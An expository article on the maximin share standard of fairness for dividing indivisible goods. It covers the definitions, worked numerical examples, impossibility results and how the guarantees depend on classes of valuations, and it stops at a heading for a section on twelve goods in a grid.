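# Maximin share fairness for indivisible goods: what it guarantees and which valuations can satisfy it

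## What does the maximin share guarantee ask for?

Fair division is the study of how to divide things among people with equal claims but different tastes. Indivisible goods must each go whole to one person, such as the paintings in an estate, the house and the car in a divorce, or the seats in a university's courses. The maximin share, or MMS, is a standard of fairness for dividing such goods when no money changes hands. For each person, it sets a minimum value that the goods she receives should have for her. That minimum depends only on her own preferences and the number of claimants.

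The older standard is proportionality, which requires that each of n people receive at least 1/n of what the whole is worth to her. People can always divide a cake or a plot of land in this way, but not always indivisible goods. If there are two people and only one good, one of them gets nothing, although she was due half. *Fair Enough* (Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang, 2018) notes that promising each person only a fraction of her proportional share does not help either, because nothing is still less than any positive fraction of a half.

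Garg and Sharma (2025), in *Exploring Relations among Fairness Notions in Discrete Fair Division*, give a milder case, in which two people share five identical goods. They can't get two and a half each, but giving three to one and two to the other seems as fair as possible. A usable standard should accept that split and reject giving all five to one person. It should also work when the goods differ and people value them differently.

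### The definition

A set M of goods is to be divided among n people, called agents. A bundle is any subset of M, including the empty set. Each agent i has a valuation vᵢ, a function that assigns a number to every bundle. The empty bundle has value 0, and adding goods never lowers a bundle's value. An allocation puts each good in exactly one of n bundles A₁, …, Aₙ, some possibly empty, and gives Aᵢ to agent i. Agent i's proportional share is vᵢ(M)/n.

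Now take one valuation v and a whole number k. The 1-out-of-k maximin share is

MMSₖ(v) = max min { v(P₁), v(P₂), …, v(Pₖ) },

where the maximum runs over all partitions of M into k bundles P₁, …, Pₖ. For each partition, look at the bundle worth least to the agent; then choose the partition that makes this least value as large as it can be. The maximin share without further qualification is the case k = n, with as many bundles as agents. A partition in which every bundle is worth at least that much to her is an MMS partition. With five identical goods worth 1 each and two agents, the share is 2. With a single good and two agents it is 0, since one of the two bundles has to be empty.

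The economist Eric Budish proposed the maximin share while studying how business schools assign course places to students. *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem* (Budish, 2011) presents it as one of two new criteria for fair outcomes, along with a new assignment mechanism. Budish's 2008 working paper of the same title gives two ways of understanding it. The first extends divide-and-choose, in which one person cuts and the other picks, to n agents. One agent divides the goods into n bundles, and all the others take a bundle before she does. If she fears the worst about their choices, she expects to get the bundle she likes least, so she divides the goods to make that bundle as good as possible. What she secures this way is her maximin share.

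The second reading places the agent behind what the economist Hervé Moulin calls a "thin veil of ignorance", where she knows the goods to be divided and her own preferences but not those of the others. Kurokawa and colleagues trace the underlying concepts to work by Moulin from 1990. Budish adds that for divisible goods and convex preferences, the best division behind the veil gives each agent an equal slice of every good, so the maximin share equals the old fair share. Indivisible goods can't be sliced this way, so the formula above defines the share instead.

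Budish illustrates the maximin share with two students and four objects: a big diamond, a small diamond, a pretty rock and an ugly rock. One student values them at 70, 25, 3 and 2, the other at 52, 40, 5 and 3, and each may take at most two. As divider, either student would do best to pair the big diamond with the ugly rock and the small diamond with the pretty rock, so their shares are 28 and 45. If one student could choose everything she wanted before the other chose anything, she would take both diamonds. The remaining rocks are worth only 5 to the first student or 8 to the second, far below their shares. The maximin share standard therefore rules out this procedure, but Budish concedes that the standard is pessimistic. If there is only one diamond and one rock, whoever gets the rock has received her full maximin share.

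### Six goods

From here on, agents may take any number of goods. Suppose an agent values six goods at 7, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2, and values a bundle at the sum of the values of its goods, so all six together are worth 24 to her. The table gives a best partition into two, three and four bundles.

| k | 24/k | A best partition | Bundle values | 1-out-of-k share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | {7, 5}, {4, 3, 3, 2} | 12, 12 | 12 |
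| 3 | 8 | {7, 2}, {5, 3}, {4, 3} | 9, 8, 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | {7}, {5}, {4, 2}, {3, 3} | 7, 5, 6, 6 | 5 |

The goods can be split into two bundles worth 12 each, and no other split makes the less valuable bundle worth more. With three bundles, an even split would give each bundle exactly 8, since the goods are worth 24 in total. This is impossible because one good is worth 7 and none is worth 1. The bundle containing the good worth 7 is therefore worth either 7 or at least 9. Since all the values are whole numbers, the least valuable of the three bundles can be worth at most 7, and the partition in the table achieves this.

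The same argument works for four bundles. The bundle containing the 7 uses at least 7 of the 24, which leaves at most 17 for the other three. A third of 17 is less than 6, and all the values are whole numbers, so at least one of those three bundles is worth at most 5.

If there are three agents, this agent's proportional share is thus 8 and her maximin share is 7. The gap of 1 arises because the goods are indivisible, and it depends only on her own valuation. Her maximin share would be 3 for five bundles, 2 for six, and 0 for seven or more, because at least one bundle would then be empty. The share never rises as the number of bundles k grows. If we take the best partition into k + 1 bundles and merge two of them, we get k bundles, the least valuable of which is worth no less than the least valuable one before.

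How far an agent's maximin share lies below her proportional share depends on how evenly she can split the goods by value. The lecture slides *Indivisible Goods* (Procaccia, 2026) give an example with two agents who each spread 100 dollars of value over seven goods, to be divided into three bundles. Each agent's proportional share is 33⅓ dollars. The first agent values the goods at 50, 30, 5, 5, 5, 3 and 2. At least one bundle must contain neither of her two most valuable goods, and the other five total 20, so her maximin share is 20. The second agent values the goods at 40, 20, 20, 10, 5, 3 and 2. She can form bundles worth 40, 30 and 30, so her maximin share is 30.

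### Below the proportional share, or above it

In these examples the maximin share never exceeds the proportional share. That holds whenever the valuation is additive, meaning that the value of each bundle is the sum of the values of its goods. Let P₁, …, Pₙ be an MMS partition. Each bundle is worth at least the maximin share, and the bundles together make up M, so

n · MMSₙ(v) ≤ v(P₁) + … + v(Pₙ) = v(M).

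Dividing by n gives MMSₙ(v) ≤ v(M)/n. The argument uses additivity only for the equals sign, where ≤ would be enough. Garg and Sharma therefore prove the bound for every superadditive valuation, one under which two disjoint bundles together are worth at least the sum of their separate values.

When goods are substitutes, neither the argument nor its conclusion holds. The extreme case is a unit-demand valuation, where a bundle is worth only as much as its best good. Someone who needs only one flat has such a valuation. Suppose the agent with the six goods can use only one of them. The whole set is then worth 7 to her, so with three agents her proportional share is 7/3. Her maximin share is 4, because she can put the goods worth 7, 5 and 4 in three different bundles.

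The maximin share of a unit-demand agent is the value of her n-th best good. She can secure that much by putting her n best goods into separate bundles. She cannot secure more, because her n − 1 best goods occupy at most n − 1 bundles, so some bundle contains none of them. With n goods worth 1 each, her maximin share is 1 and her proportional share is 1/n. No valuation gives a larger ratio of maximin share to proportional share, since the maximin share cannot exceed the value of all the goods together.

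This reverses the relation between the two standards that holds for an additive agent. For her, any allocation that gives her the proportional share also gives her the maximin share, so the maximin share is the weaker demand. For the unit-demand agent just described, a single good worth 3 meets the proportional share of 7/3 but misses the maximin share of 4. A third standard, envy-freeness, requires that no agent prefer another's bundle to her own. Kurokawa and colleagues note that, for additive valuations, an envy-free allocation is proportional and a proportional allocation gives everyone her maximin share. When valuations are not additive, an envy-free allocation may leave an agent with less than her maximin share.

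### Full shares and fractions of them

The guarantee itself is a demand on an allocation. An exact MMS allocation gives every agent at least her full maximin share, each by her own valuation:

vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ MMSₙ(vᵢ) for every agent i.

An α-MMS allocation, for α between 0 and 1, gives every agent i at least α times her maximin share: vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ α · MMSₙ(vᵢ).

An agent's MMS partition is used only to calculate the agent's share, and the final allocation need not contain any of its bundles. Suppose the agent with values 7, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 shares the goods with two others. The second agent has the same values in reverse order, and the third values every good at 4. Their maximin shares are 7, 7 and 8. If the first agent takes the first two goods, the second takes the last two and the third takes the middle pair, they receive 12, 12 and 8. This is an exact MMS allocation, although it follows neither of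 the first two agents' MMS partitions shown above. The agents' different tastes made this easy, but such differences do not always help, and for three or more agents with additive valuations, exact MMS allocations sometimes do not exist.

That failure is the reason for α. A 3/4-MMS allocation must give an agent whose share is 7 a bundle she values at 5.25 or more. The good worth 5 is not enough on its own, but the goods worth 4 and 2 are enough together. If α drops to 2/3, she needs only about 4.67, so the good worth 5 suffices. The requirement stays the same if an agent states her values in different units, because multiplying a valuation by a positive constant multiplies its maximin share by the same constant. Nobody has to compare one agent's satisfaction with another's. Another way to weaken the requirement is to guarantee the full share but compute it with more than n bundles.

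Guaranteeing each agent a fixed fraction of her maximin share makes sense, although the same relaxation is useless for proportionality. With one good and several agents, every maximin share is 0, so any allocation meets it. More generally, if an agent has an additive valuation and gives every good a positive value, her maximin share is 0 only when there are fewer goods than agents, and then some agent must receive nothing under any allocation.

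Kurokawa and colleagues applied the idea on Spliddit, a public fair-division website launched in November 2014. Visitors distributed a fixed pool of points over the goods. The program looked first for an envy-free allocation. If it found none, it looked for a proportional one, and if that also failed, for an allocation with the largest α it could reach. Among the allocations that met the strongest attainable standard, it picked one with the highest total value. The site switched to a different rule in May 2016.

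### Why not promise more?

Babaioff and Feige (2022), in *Fair Shares*, prove that no rule more generous than the maximin share can always be satisfied for every agent, even though the maximin share can look low, particularly to the agent who receives a rock. They define a share as any rule that takes an agent's valuation and the number of agents and returns a value no greater than that of all the goods together. The rule cannot depend on what the other agents want or on the names of the goods. A share is feasible for a class of valuations if, whatever valuations from the class the agents hold, some allocation gives each of them at least the value the rule prescribes. The proportional share, the maximin share and the rule that assigns everyone zero are all shares in this sense.

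Suppose a rule guarantees every agent with valuation v more than MMSₙ(v), and all n agents have this valuation. Every allocation partitions the goods into n bundles, and by the definition of the maximin share, at least one bundle is worth at most MMSₙ(v). The agent who receives it gets less than the rule guarantees, so the rule is not feasible.

If three agents all value the six goods at 7, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2, the partition into bundles worth 9, 8 and 7 gives each of them at least her maximin share, which is 7. The arbitrator could not promise each agent 7.5, because no partition gives all three that much.

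The argument works for any class of valuations, additive or not, because the imaginary agents are all copies of an agent already in the class. It shows that no feasible share can exceed the maximin share, but not that the maximin share is itself feasible, since real agents may have different valuations. When the maximin share is feasible, it is the only feasible share that is at least as large as every other. When it is not, but α-MMS allocations always exist for the class, α times the maximin share is a feasible share and is at least α times as large as any other. Any share guarantee can therefore be measured as a fraction of the maximin share, even if its definition does not mention maximin shares.

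Discounting the maximin share affects an agent's incentive to report her valuation honestly. Babaioff and Feige consider a cautious agent who reports a valuation and judges the resulting guarantee by the least valuable bundle that would satisfy it. If the guarantee is the full maximin share, she cannot improve it by lying. Her false report also has an MMS partition, and every bundle in it would satisfy the guarantee. By her true valuation, the worst of those bundles is worth at most her true maximin share, because that share is the most the worst bundle can be worth in any partition.

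An agent promised three quarters of her maximin share can raise the minimum she is guaranteed by misreporting her values. Suppose two agents divide three goods, which one of them values at 4, 3 and 1. Her maximin share is 4, from the bundles {4} and {3, 1}, so she is promised 3 and the arbitrator may give her only the second good. If she reports 4, 2 and 2 instead, the promise is still 3, but neither the second nor the third good meets it alone. Any bundle that does must contain the first good or both of the others, so it is truly worth at least 4 to her. The same kind of manipulation exists for every fraction α strictly between 0 and 1. Whether she actually receives more depends on the procedure and on the other agents.

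### The difficulty of computing a share

With six goods, an agent can find her share by hand. A few lines of argument covered all 122 ways to sort them into at most three bundles. The number of ways grows exponentially with the number of goods, and no known shortcut avoids that growth in every case. Computing the maximin share is NP-hard, as Babaioff and Feige recall, even for additive valuations and only two agents. A method that always ran in polynomial time, meaning within a fixed power of the input size, would yield polynomial-time methods for thousands of other problems, and most computer scientists believe those problems have none.

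Computing a maximin share is hard because a quick method would also solve Partition, a standard hard problem. Partition is the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers with total T can be split into two parts with equal sums. If the numbers are an additive agent's values for a set of goods, her 1-out-of-2 share is T/2 when an equal split exists and smaller otherwise. It is also hard to confirm that a proposed allocation gives an agent her full share, because one must know that no partition would have secured her more.

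Good approximations are much easier to compute. Kurokawa and colleagues use a 1997 method by Gerhard Woeginger that, for any fixed error ε > 0, finds in polynomial time a partition whose least valuable bundle is worth at least 1 − ε times an additive agent's maximin share. Some exact cases are also easy, such as that of a unit-demand agent, whose maximin share is the n-th value when her goods are sorted from most to least valuable.

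An additive valuation can be described with one number per good, but a general valuation needs a separate number for every bundle, and thirty goods form more than a billion bundles. Algorithms for general valuations therefore use queries instead of taking the whole list as input. In a value query, the agent reports her value for a given bundle. In a demand query, which is more powerful, she sees a price on each good and picks a bundle that maximizes her value minus its total price.

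### The classes of valuations

The guarantee an arbitrator can promise depends on how agents value goods in combination. The most important classes of valuations all exclude complementarity, where goods are worth more together than separately, but they differ in how much substitution they allow. The next table gives one example of each class, listing the value of every non-empty bundle of three goods a, b and c.

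| Valuation | a | b | c | ab | ac | bc | abc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, values 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Unit-demand, values 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Budget-additive, values 3, 2, 1 and cap 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Submodular | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| XOS | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Subadditive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Additive valuations are the usual starting point, partly because, as Kurokawa and colleagues point out, people find it hard to state preferences over combinations of goods, and some fair-division tools in use require only a value for each good. Unit-demand valuations are at the other extreme, because a second good adds value only if it is better than the first.

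A budget-additive valuation lies in between. It is the sum of the goods' values, up to a cap B. For example, an heir values an estate this way if she will sell whatever she inherits to pay off a debt of B and has no use for money beyond that. In the table the cap is 4, so a and b together are worth 4 instead of 5. Additive valuations are the special case in which B is at least the total value of all the goods.

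All of these are submodular. A valuation is submodular if a good adds no more value to a larger bundle than to a smaller one contained in it. Economists call this decreasing marginal values. In symbols, v(S ∪ {g}) − v(S) ≥ v(T ∪ {g}) − v(T) whenever S is contained in T and g is not in T. Garg and Sharma list an equivalent condition that is often easier to use: v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≤ v(S) + v(T) for all bundles S and T.

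Under an additive valuation, a good adds the same value to every bundle, so the condition holds with equality. Under a unit-demand valuation, a good adds the amount, if any, by which its value exceeds that of the best good already in the bundle, and the best good in a larger bundle is worth at least as much. Under a budget-additive valuation, a good adds the smaller of its own value and the room left under the cap, and a larger bundle leaves no more room.

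In the submodular row of the table, an agent wants to cover four topics with three books. Book a covers topics 1 and 2, book b covers 2 and 3, and book c covers 3 and 4. A bundle is worth the number of topics it covers. Book b adds two topics on its own, one when the agent already has a, and none when the agent has both a and c. This valuation is not budget-additive, because ab would require a cap of 3 while ac is worth 4. It is not unit-demand either, because ab is worth more than either book alone. The submodular class therefore contains both of these simpler families and also valuations that belong to neither. Neither family contains the other. The unit-demand row is not budget-additive, because it would need a cap of 3, which would make bc worth 3 instead of 2. The budget-additive row is not unit-demand, because ab is worth more than either good alone.

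An XOS valuation is the maximum of several additive valuations, called clauses. For example, an agent may have several possible uses for the goods but be able to pursue only one. Each clause lists the goods' values for one use, and the agent picks the use that makes her bundle worth the most. The example in the table has two clauses, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so a and b serve one use and c serves another. The bundle ab is worth 2 under the first clause, while ac is worth 1 under either clause.

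This valuation is not submodular. Adding b to c contributes nothing, because c and bc are both worth 1, but adding b to the larger bundle ac raises the value from 1 to 2. Having a makes it worthwhile to switch to the first purpose, for which b is useful.

In the other direction, every submodular valuation is XOS. For any bundle S, we can build a clause by giving the agent the goods in S one at a time, in some order, and assigning each good the value it adds when it arrives. Goods outside S get 0. The clause adds up to v(S) on S. On any other bundle T it gives at most v(T), because the goods T shares with S would add at least as much if they arrived without the others, by submodularity, and the remaining goods in T cannot lower its value. The maximum of these clauses over all S is therefore v. For the three books, taken in the order a, b, c, the clause for the full set is (2, 1, 1). It gives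 the correct value of 4 for the full set but only 3 for ac, whose true value is 4. The clause (2, 0, 2) gives ac its true value.

The widest of these classes is the class of subadditive valuations, which satisfy v(S ∪ T) ≤ v(S) + v(T) for all bundles S and T. Two bundles are therefore never worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Every XOS valuation is subadditive. The clause that determines v(S ∪ T) gives S and T values that add up to at least v(S ∪ T), and these values are at most v(S) and v(T) because v is the maximum over all clauses.

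The last row of the table shows that the converse is false. In that row, every non-empty bundle short of the full set is worth 1, and the full set is worth 2. If this valuation were the maximum of additive clauses, one clause would have to assign exactly 2 to the full set and at most 1 to each pair. Each good occurs in two of the three pairs ab, ac and bc, so that clause's values for the pairs would sum to twice 2, or 4. But three values of at most 1 sum to at most 3, so no such clause exists.

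The calculation also explains why XOS valuations are called fractionally subadditive. If fractions of bundles together cover every good exactly once, such a valuation cannot value the whole set above the total value of those fractions. Here, half of each of the three pairs forms such a cover worth 3/2, but the whole set is worth 2. Ordinary subadditivity considers only covers by whole bundles, and it allows the value of 2 because any smaller bundles that cover the set are worth at least 2 in total.

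The classes therefore form a chain, in which each is strictly larger than the one before:

additive ⊂ submodular ⊂ XOS ⊂ subadditive.

Unit-demand and budget-additive valuations are submodular. Badanidiyuru, Dobzinski and Oren (2018), in *Optimization with Demand Oracles*, record the same chain in a study of a buyer with a limited budget. A guarantee for one class holds for every class inside it, and a counterexample in one class also applies to every class that contains it. With three agents and three goods, no partition does better than one good per bundle, so the last three rows of the table have maximin shares of 2, 1 and 1, above the proportional shares of 4/3, 2/3 and 2/3. In the additive row, the maximin share of 1 is below the proportional share of 2, which is the usual order.

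Without subadditivity, no positive fraction of the maximin share can be guaranteed in general. Suppose two agents share four goods a, b, c and d. The first values a bundle at 1 if it contains both a and b, or both c and d, and at 0 otherwise. The second values a bundle at 1 if it contains both a and c, or both b and d, and at 0 otherwise. Each agent can divide the goods into two bundles worth 1 to her, so both maximin shares are 1. But each of the first agent's pairs has a good in common with each of the second agent's pairs, so if one agent receives a bundle worth 1 to her, the other receives a bundle worth 0 to her.

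## Which valuations let simple arguments give everyone a full share?

The two agents who share the goods a, b, c and d cannot both get their full shares, partly because single goods are worthless to them and partly because they want different pairs. If each were satisfied with either ab or cd, one could take ab and the other cd, and both would get their full shares.

### Identical agents

If all n agents have the same valuation v, an MMS partition for one agent is an MMS partition for all of them, and each of its n bundles is worth at least MMSₙ(v) to every agent. Giving each agent any one of these bundles therefore produces an exact MMS allocation. The proof uses only the definition of the share, so it works for substitutes, complements or any mixture of the two.

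Some benchmarks cannot be met in this way. One is the AnyPrice share, the highest value an agent can guarantee herself with a budget of 1/n of the total price of the goods, whatever the individual prices are. It is never below the maximin share, and *Approximating APS Under Submodular and XOS Valuations with Binary Marginals* (Kulkarni, Kulkarni and Mehta, 2023) gives an example of two agents with the same valuation for whom it is at least twice as large. In every allocation between these two, the worse bundle is worth at most the maximin share, so one agent gets no more than half of her AnyPrice share.

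Finding the allocation can be hard even though it exists, because doing so for two agents with the same additive valuation would solve the Partition problem. When the agents share a submodular valuation, *Approximation Algorithms for Maximin Fair Division* (2017) gives a polynomial-time method that guarantees each agent 1/9 of her share, and *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods* (2017) raises this to 1/3.

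### Two additive agents

Two agents with different additive valuations can use cut-and-choose. The first agent splits the goods into two bundles P₁ and P₂ that form an MMS partition for her, and the second takes whichever she prefers. The first agent gets her full share from either bundle. For the second agent, with valuation v,

max { v(P₁), v(P₂) } ≥ v(M)/2 ≥ MMS₂(v).

The better of two parts is worth at least half of their total, and an additive agent's maximin share is at most half the value of all the goods.

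In one example, an agent values six goods at 7, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2, and another agent has the same values in reverse order. Both have a maximin share of 12. If the first agent cuts, she puts the first two goods in one bundle and the other four in a second, each worth 12 to her. The second agent values these bundles at 5 and 19, so she takes the second. If the second agent cuts instead, she gets 12 and the first agent gets 19. Both orders give exact MMS allocations, but the chooser does much better here.

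The argument that the cutter gets her full share works for any valuation, so cut-and-choose gives both people their full shares whenever the chooser's valuation is additive. The chooser gets her full share even if the cutter divides the goods imperfectly. For example, an additive cutter who finds the exact partition too hard to compute can use Woeginger's approximation, and only she may lose a fraction ε of her share.

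The argument for the chooser needs both inequalities. The first holds for every subadditive valuation and the second for every superadditive one, and only additive valuations are both. The procedure also guarantees a full share for a few other valuations, but for different reasons. A unit-demand chooser's maximin share is the value of her second-best good, and she can take the part that contains her best one. The procedure also works for two agents whose values are additive up to a budget cap.

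Cut-and-choose extends to n agents if n − 1 of them share a valuation, which can be of any kind, and the remaining agent is additive. The n − 1 agents divide the goods into an MMS partition for their shared valuation, and the additive agent chooses first. Her favorite of the n bundles is worth at least v(M)/n to her, which is at least her maximin share. Each of the other agents gets at least their maximin share from any remaining bundle. If two agents choose using valuations that differ from the one used to make the partition, the same bundle may be the only one good enough for either of them. With three or more additive agents, an exact MMS allocation sometimes doesn't exist.

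### Unit-demand agents

A unit-demand agent's maximin share is the value of her n-th best good. Every such agent gets her share if the agents take turns, in any order, each picking her favorite remaining good. When an agent's turn comes, the others have taken at most n − 1 goods, so at least one of her n best goods remains, and her pick is worth at least as much as that good. Leftover goods can go to anyone, since extra goods never lower a bundle's value. If there are fewer goods than agents, every share is 0, so any allocation works.

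Suppose three unit-demand agents all value six goods at 7, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2. Each has a maximin share of 4. The first agent picks the good worth 7, the second picks the good worth 5, and the third picks the good worth 4, which equals her share. The last agent does worst when everyone has the same values. If the second agent has these values in reverse order instead, she picks the sixth good, which is worth 7 to her, and the third agent gets the good she values at 5.

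Babaioff and Feige point out that agents have no reason to misrepresent their values in this procedure. Each agent picks once, so her best choice is her favorite good among those still available. In their version, the last agent keeps all the remaining goods.

The procedure gives every agent at least the value of her n-th best good, but this guarantees her full maximin share only if a second good adds little value. For example, an additive agent with the same six values has a maximin share of 7 but may get only the good worth 5 if she picks second. The proof for unit-demand agents works because each agent has n different goods, any one of which gives her a full maximin share.

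### Matroid-rank valuations

A matroid-rank valuation is a submodular valuation under which every good adds either 0 or 1 to the value of any bundle. For a collector who wants one stamp from each country, a stamp adds 1 if its country is new to the bundle and 0 otherwise. Barman and Verma (2020), in *Existence and Computation of Maximin Fair Allocations Under Matroid-Rank Valuations*, mention the allocation of public housing among ethnic groups, where a set of flats is worth the number of group members who can each have their own suitable flat.

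The name comes from matroids, which generalise linear independence. A bundle is independent if its value equals the number of goods in it. The value of any bundle is the size of its largest independent subset. If one independent bundle is larger than another, you can add some good from the larger to the smaller and the result is still independent.

Barman and Verma prove that agents with matroid-rank valuations always have an exact MMS allocation that also maximizes total value, and that an algorithm can find it in polynomial time using only value queries. The proof first shows that the shares are never too large in total, then moves value from agents with more than their share to those with less.

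For the first step, take any k agents and let μᵢ be the 1-out-of-k share of agent i. Let T be any set of goods. Agent i can divide all the goods into k bundles worth at least μᵢ each. Within a bundle, the goods outside T add at most 1 apiece, and the goods inside T are worth at most vᵢ(T) together. Summing over her k bundles gives

k · μᵢ ≤ |M \ T| + k · vᵢ(T),

where |M \ T| is the number of goods outside T. Dividing by k and then adding up over the k agents gives

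μ₁ + … + μₖ ≤ |M \ T| + v₁(T) + … + vₖ(T).

For the same reason, the right-hand side is also an upper limit on the total value these agents can get from any allocation. The matroid union theorem states that for some T the best allocation reaches this limit. The sum of the shares is therefore at most the highest total value the agents can get together.

The second step starts from an allocation with the highest possible total value, in which every agent's bundle is independent and goods that add no value are set aside. If some agent has less than her share, she takes a good that would add 1 to her bundle's value. Its previous owner replaces it with a good from someone else, and so on, until the chain reaches an agent with more than her share, who gives up a good without replacing it. The first agent gains 1, the last loses 1, and everyone in between keeps the same value. Since all values are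 whole numbers, the last agent still has at least her share.

For example, suppose three agents divide nine goods. Agent A can use goods 1 to 3, agent B can use all nine, and agent C can use goods 4 to 9. Each usable good is worth 1, so their maximin shares are 1, 3 and 2. Giving goods 1 to 3 to B and the rest to C achieves the highest total value, 9, but leaves A with nothing. B has exactly her share, so she can give up a good only if she gets another in return. A therefore takes good 1 from B, and B takes good 4 from C. The agents now have bundles worth 1, 3 and 5, and the total is still 9.

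Such a chain always exists. Consider the group formed by the deficient agent and the owners of all goods that chains starting from her can reach. Each of these goods has an owner, because a chain ending at an unowned good would raise a total that is already as high as possible. Suppose nobody in the group had more than her share. The group would then hold less than the sum of its members' shares, and so less than it could obtain by the first step, which applies because a share computed with n bundles is no larger than one computed with fewer. Matroid theory then gives a chain from the group to a good that no member owns, which contradicts the choice of group.

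Barman and Verma always use a shortest chain, because exchanges along it keep every bundle independent. Each chain lowers the total shortfall by 1, so with m goods the process ends after at most n · m chains.

Evening out the agents' values does not always give everyone her maximin share. One natural rule makes the worst-off agent as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. Barman and Verma cite matroid-rank examples in which every allocation chosen by this rule leaves someone below her maximin share. Their own method compares each agent's value with her own share instead of with the other agents' values. It also gives each agent her AnyPrice share, since Kulkarni and colleagues prove that the AnyPrice share and the maximin share are equal under matroid-rank valuations.

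### Two agents and a square of four goods

Cut-and-choose can fail when the chooser's valuation is not additive. Suppose the four goods form a square, with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. One agent wants a row, ab or cd, and the other wants a column, ac or bd. The table gives three versions of their valuations. In each version, the two agents' valuations differ only in which pairs they want.

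| Version | One good | Wanted pair | Other pair | Three or four goods | Maximin share | Largest fraction both can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| XOS | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Submodular | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3/4 |

Each agent can split the square into her two wanted pairs, each worth as much to her as all four goods. No bundle is worth more, so that value is her maximin share.

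The same argument rules out an exact MMS allocation in all three versions. The first agent gets her full share only if her bundle contains a row, and the second only if hers contains a column. This also holds for bundles of three goods, since any three goods in the square include a whole row and a whole column. Every row shares a good with every column, so the agents cannot both get their full shares. One of them gets at most the next lower value, which is 0, 1 or 3, depending on the version. If the first agent gets the top row and the second gets the bottom row, the first has her full share and the second has this next lower value, so the fractions in the last column of the table are correct.

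The first version is the earlier example with complementary goods. The chooser values both rows at zero, so the better one is worth less than half of the total. When the complements are less extreme, each agent can be guaranteed a positive fraction of her share. In one of a family of examples by Garg and Sharma, a single good is worth 1, a wanted pair 10, any other pair 2, three goods 11 and all four 20. Both agents have a share of 10, but every allocation leaves one of them with at most 2, so the best guarantee is 1/5 of the share. Other choices of these values make this fraction arbitrarily small.

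In the second version, the first agent's valuation is the maximum of two additive clauses. In one, a and b are worth 1 each, and in the other, c and d are worth 1 each. The second agent's clauses do the same for the columns, so both valuations are XOS. The better part is worth at least half the total, as it is for any subadditive agent. The second inequality fails instead, because half the total is 1 while the share is 2.

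No example with two subadditive agents is worse than this one, so the largest fraction of the maximin share that can always be guaranteed to both is exactly 1/2. Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues (2025), in *Maximin Share Guarantees for Few Agents with Subadditive Valuations*, observe that cut-and-choose still gives the cutter her full share and the chooser at least half her value for all the goods. The chooser's share cannot exceed her value for all the goods, so she gets at least half her share. For an arbitrary number of subadditive agents, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward Constant-Factor Maximin Share Guarantees for Subadditive Valuations*, note that nobody knows whether any fixed fraction can be guaranteed.

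The third version comes from *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods*, with all values doubled here. A good adds 2 to the empty bundle, 1 or 2 to a single good, 0 or 1 to a pair, and 0 to three goods. It never adds more to a bundle than the least it can add to a bundle with one fewer good, so the valuation is submodular.

The XOS and submodular versions also show that Barman and Verma's theorem needs both of its conditions. In the XOS version, every good adds 0 or 1, but returns do not always diminish. On a, b and c alone, the first agent's valuation is the same as the earlier three-good XOS example, which is not submodular. In the submodular version, returns diminish, but a good can add 0, 1 or 2, and with even this one intermediate value allowed, an exact MMS allocation may not exist.

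Another example by Barman and Verma, which fits into the same square, lowers the limit for submodular agents below 3/4. Let a and d be worth 2 each, and b and c worth 1 each. The first agent counts only the best good she has from each column, and the second counts only the best good she has from each row. A row is then worth 3 to the first agent, and a column is worth 3 to the second, so both have shares of 3.

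The goods are worth 6 in total, so both agents can reach 3 only if every good counts for its owner and each agent holds goods worth exactly 3. The first agent would again need a row and the second a column, which is impossible. One of them therefore gets at most 2, or 2/3 of her share. These valuations are sums of two unit-demand valuations, one for each row or column, so the exact guarantee can fail even slightly beyond unit demand. Christodoulou and colleagues list 2/3 as the best possible fraction for two submodular agents, and other researchers have shown that it is always achievable.

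With two agents, such a failure requires at least four goods. With three goods, an agent whose share is positive has an MMS partition that separates one good from the other two. If the agents separate different goods x and y, the first can take x and the second can take the remaining two, which include y. If they separate the same good, they have the same partition and can take one part each. An agent whose share is 0 needs no goods, so the other can take all three.

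*Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods* extends the submodular square to n agents and 2n goods, and again no allocation gives every agent more than 3/4 of their maximin share. All but one of the agents in this example have the same valuation, so the version of cut-and-choose that allows one agent to differ also depends on that agent being additive.

Feige (2026), in *On MMS allocations with few items*, uses fewer goods. For three agents, he starts with the square and adds a third agent, who wants a diagonal (ad or bc), and a large good that everyone values at 4 by itself. At least two agents do not get the large good. Each of them would need a pair she wants from the square, but once one takes hers, the other does not want the remaining pair. Five goods are therefore enough to prevent an exact MMS allocation for three submodular agents.

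For n agents, Feige uses a larger set of small goods and gives each agent a different way to halve it, which takes about n + log₂ n goods. He also proves a nearly matching positive result. When n is large and extra goods never lower an agent's value, an exact MMS allocation always exists if there are at most about n + 0.93 log₂ n goods. With so few goods, most bundles in any agent's MMS partition contain a single good, so most agents can get their full share from one good each, much as unit-demand agents do.

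## Why can full shares be impossible under additive valuations?

A bundle is acceptable to an agent if it is worth at least her full share. Like the chooser in cut-and-choose, every additive agent has at least one acceptable bundle in any partition into n bundles, because the best bundle is worth at least her proportional share. The agent who wanted a row in the square of four goods had no acceptable bundle when the bundles were columns, but her valuation was not additive.

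Additive agents can therefore miss their full shares only by competing for the same bundles. With three agents, each agent finds all three bundles in her own MMS partition acceptable. If the other two can pick different acceptable bundles from it, she takes the one that remains and everyone has a full share. So in any counterexample with three agents, the other two must each accept exactly one bundle in her partition, and it must be the same bundle. Feige, Sapir and Tauber (2021) use this condition in *A tight negative example for MMS fair allocations* to narrow down the possible counterexamples.

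### Twelve goods in a grid

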